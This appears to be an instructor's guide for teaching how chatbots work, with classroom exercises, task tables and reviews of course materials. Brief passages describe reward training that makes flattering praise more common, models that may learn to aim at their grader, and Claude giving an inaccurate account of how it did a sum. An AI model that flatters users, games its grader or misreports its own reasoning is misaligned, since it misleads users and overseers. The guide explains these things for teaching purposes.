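Before class, an instructor can give the same request to a base model and to the assistant made from it, such as two versions of Ai2's Olmo 3. "What should I take to a job interview?" works well, because a base model may continue it with more questions, as if it were part of a careers page. The instructor can hand out the two printouts without labels and ask students which one continues a text and which one answers a person. The next step is to give the base model "Here are five things to take to a job interview: 1.", and it will probably write the list. CSET compares this to an improv partner who carries on the scene. Base models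 are erratic, so each prompt should be run several times beforehand.

Students can act out reward training in groups. Each group gets a bag of ten slips with possible replies to a student's essay. Five read "Great essay!" and five read "The date in your second paragraph is wrong." One student draws a slip, reads it out and puts it back. Another student approves or disapproves of the reply according to a hidden card. After each approval, the first student adds another slip with the same reply. In some groups the card reads "approve of whatever makes you feel good". In the others it reads "approve only if the reply matches the answer sheet", which stands in for an automatic check.

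After about 16 draws, a group with the first card will typically have added ten slips of praise. Its bag then holds 15 slips of praise and five corrections, so praise has risen from half the replies to three quarters. In groups with the answer sheet, corrections become more common instead. The instructor can then ask what would happen to a brilliant reply that nobody had put in the bag. It would never earn approval, however many rounds the group played, because it could never be drawn.

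Students then spend half an hour on six tasks for a current chatbot. The instructor can ask them to write "pass" or "fail" for each one, with a reason based on the task, not the chatbot's personality. Students can use the four questions for judging a task, such as whether software can check the answer.

| Task | What earlier results suggest |
|---|---|
| Count the r's in an invented word, "strarrberry" (there are five) | Probably a pass, especially if the model spells the word out |
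| Multiply two eight-digit numbers | A pass if the model runs code, less certain if it answers at once |
| Answer a familiar riddle with the trick removed, with reasoning turned off | Uncertain: models often give the answer to the original riddle |
| Read the time from a photo of a clock with hands | Uncertain, though scores have been rising fast |
| Say where a street scene is | Probably a pass |
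| With search off, give the title of the teacher's undergraduate dissertation | The model can't know it, but may invent one |

The street scene is included because the rule "good at text, bad at pictures" predicts that a model will fail on it. In *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, their guide for instructors, Bergstrom and West describe playing GeoGuessr, a game about identifying places from street photographs, against OpenAI's o3. The model beat them almost every time, even though it saw only one screenshot and they could move around and read the signs. A screenshot is also better for class use, since a photo file may contain its location.

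Students can run each task three times, starting a new conversation each time. A model that misreads a clock one time in three will still get all three tries right about 30% of the time, so three correct answers don't prove it is reliable. Seeing the answers vary may also be useful. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people who never see this variation come to treat a chatbot as a knowledgeable expert.

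| Step | Idea | Likely misunderstanding | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and assistant (15 minutes) | Further training turns a program that continues text into one that answers | The base model is the real one, and the assistant is a mask | Both come from training, and the later training changed the same weights |
| Reward training (20 minutes) | Replies that score well become more common, whatever the score measures | The model wants approval | The bag wanted nothing, and only its contents changed. Some models may learn to aim at their grader, but that takes separate evidence |
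| Six tasks (30 minutes) | Ability varies from task to task | One failure proves it is useless, or one success proves it is reliable | Ask how often it succeeds at this task, with these tools |

In the last ten minutes, students answer the opening question again and compare the two answers.

### A short explanation without mathematics

This one takes exactly 150 words:

> A language model is a program that has learned from a huge collection of text to predict how likely each possible next piece of text is. To write, software picks one likely piece, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. By learning to predict text, the model picked up grammar, facts and some ways of solving problems, although nobody programmed these in. Developers then trained it further on example answers. It also wrote many answers of its own, and training made it more likely to produce the kinds that people or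 automatic checks scored highly. That is why it answers questions instead of continuing them, and can work through a problem step by step. It doesn't look up its answers in a stored copy of the text, though a chatbot may search the web or run code. It can do expert work and still state false things fluently, so important claims need checking.

Anyone who shortens this explanation should keep the sentence about further training, because stopping at prediction gives students the autocomplete picture again. They should also keep both halves of the last sentence, because without "expert work" students may draw the same conclusion that many did at Virginia Tech.

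### Four questions students ask

*Does it look things up?* A chatbot with a search tool can fetch a page and use what is there. Without one, it answers from its weights, which hold no list of facts to consult. When an answer includes a link, students can open it to check whether the page supports the claim. Bergstrom and West suggest asking for quotations from famous people and then trying to trace them. When they did this, ChatGPT attributed a line to Noam Chomsky that he never wrote.

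*Does it understand?* Experts disagree, partly because they mean different things by the word. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives evidence on both sides. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do well on visual puzzles by using surface shortcuts. But Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. For a student, the practical test is again to change a problem's numbers, names or wording and see whether the model still gets it right. A high test score doesn't show whether a model is conscious, which is a separate question.

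*Why does it make things up?* The model learned to produce likely text, and it can produce a likely-sounding birthday without having the real one. Developers then compared models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which rewarded guessing. A better prompt helps when the model has misinterpreted the request, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Asking twice and distrusting answers that disagree helps more, but some wrong answers come out the same both times. Important answers should therefore be checked against a source outside the chatbot.

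*Does anyone know how it works?* A chatbot's developers know how they built and trained it and can see every number inside it, but they can rarely say why it gave a particular answer. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out, because it may make up its explanation. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 in a sum that it had done another way.

### Existing materials

Bergstrom and West's *Modern-day oracles or bullshit machines?* (2025) is the fullest of the courses compared here, with 18 lessons of five to ten minutes. They call it a humanities course, and it mostly covers when and why to use a chatbot, and when not to. The instructor guide is the best part. It includes a script for a Turing test, in which students chat with a person and a machine and vote on which is which. In another exercise, students write possible uses of a chatbot on sticky notes and arrange them from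 terrible to great.

The course explains prediction and human feedback well, but some of its conclusions go further than the evidence. Its first lesson tells students not to think that these models are "capable of logical reasoning". That was arguable in February 2025, but it is hard to defend now that models have done research mathematics. In a later lesson, *No, They Aren't Doing That*, Bergstrom and West state flatly that models have no consciousness, no fear and no theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe). They rightly point out that a model's answers on a psychological test don't show that it reaches them as a person would, but this is only a reason to doubt that models have these things.

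The same lesson teaches that a model can't report why it did something. This rule works well for students, though the experiments on Claude suggest a weaker one, that a model's account is sometimes accurate but a reader can't tell when. The lesson ends by asking students to design a test of the accuracy of a model's account of itself, which is a better exercise than memorising the rule.

Other materials cover less and are easier to fit into an existing course. *An LLM literacy project* (Christensen, 2026) contains seven interactive explainers from the University of New Mexico, first made for fifteen colleagues from across the university. A University of Illinois course page suits students who already know a little about machine learning.

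| Material | What it needs | Good for | What a teacher should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Unplugged* | Paper, dice, a short book | Counting and drawing words | It aims to teach that ChatGPT and the handmade model "work the same way". They write by the same loop, but ChatGPT doesn't count, and it had further training |
| Pope and Tedre's Little Language Machine | A laptop with a browser | Watching training happen | More data doesn't end false statements |
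| Fan and colleagues' tutorial | About 15 minutes online | Seeing all three training stages | Playing the model may suggest that it has aims |
| Christensen's explainers | 10–25 minutes each | Private study without mathematics | Practical advice, since the guides to use and ethics are only planned |
| Bergstrom and West's course | Short readings and discussion | Judging when to use a chatbot | Evidence of what current models can do |
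| CSET's explainer | One short reading | Preparing for the first class | Newer examples, since its screenshots come from an early OpenAI model |
| University of Illinois page | Some background in AI | Linking language models to the rest of machine learning | Models don't train on "roughly all text on the Internet", because developers filter out most of it |

### Failures that go out of date

Teachers like to show a chatbot making a silly mistake, but these examples become outdated. Bergstrom and West already describe trouble with arithmetic and with counting the r's in "strawberry" as a feature of early versions, and they keep a public log of changes because they expect parts of their course to become wrong. Models have also improved at reading graphs. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 typically got 11 of 26 questions right on a test of motion graphs, and GPT-5 got 24.

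Famous examples go out of date fastest because developers can train models on them. Examples that depend on one model's quirk aren't much better. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), GPT-5.2 got one question about relative motion wrong in 97% of attempts, although 87% of 267 first-year physics students had got it right. The researchers traced the failure to the word "comoving", introduced in translation, and used "attached" instead for their reported results. A teacher who showed only the original question would have misled students into thinking the model couldn't do the physics. Showing both versions would teach them how much one word can affect a model's answer.

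Examples stay useful longer when they follow from how models work. A model without search will still lack information about a private meeting, even as models get better at indicating when they lack information, and the same prompt will still get different answers. For other examples, teachers can write new riddles and draw new clocks each year, test them the day before class, and record the model, settings and date. An old screenshot is still useful if students run the same prompt and explain what has changed.

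### Checking whether the lesson worked

A lecturer could improve on the published studies without much effort. Students could put a private code on their answers, so that the before and after versions can be matched without names. The lecturer could choose at random which seminar groups have the lesson this month and which have it next month, test everyone in between, and test them again at the end of term. With 50 students in each half, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

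The questions matter as much as the design. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a four-question quiz for people who have just had an explanation of how language models work. One question asks for the name of the mechanism that handles context ("attention"), which a student could memorise without understanding it. Another distinguishes between drawing from the most likely words and always taking the most probable one, but a third blurs that distinction because its only sensible answer is that models repeatedly predict "the next most likely word".

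It is better to ask students what would happen in specific cases. Could a model trained only on accurate pages still get the mayor's birthday wrong? If you correct a chatbot today, will it make the same mistake tomorrow in a new conversation? Students can also predict a model's results on six new tasks, and the lecturer can count the correct predictions. This would show whether students had become better at judging the models or only more suspicious of them.
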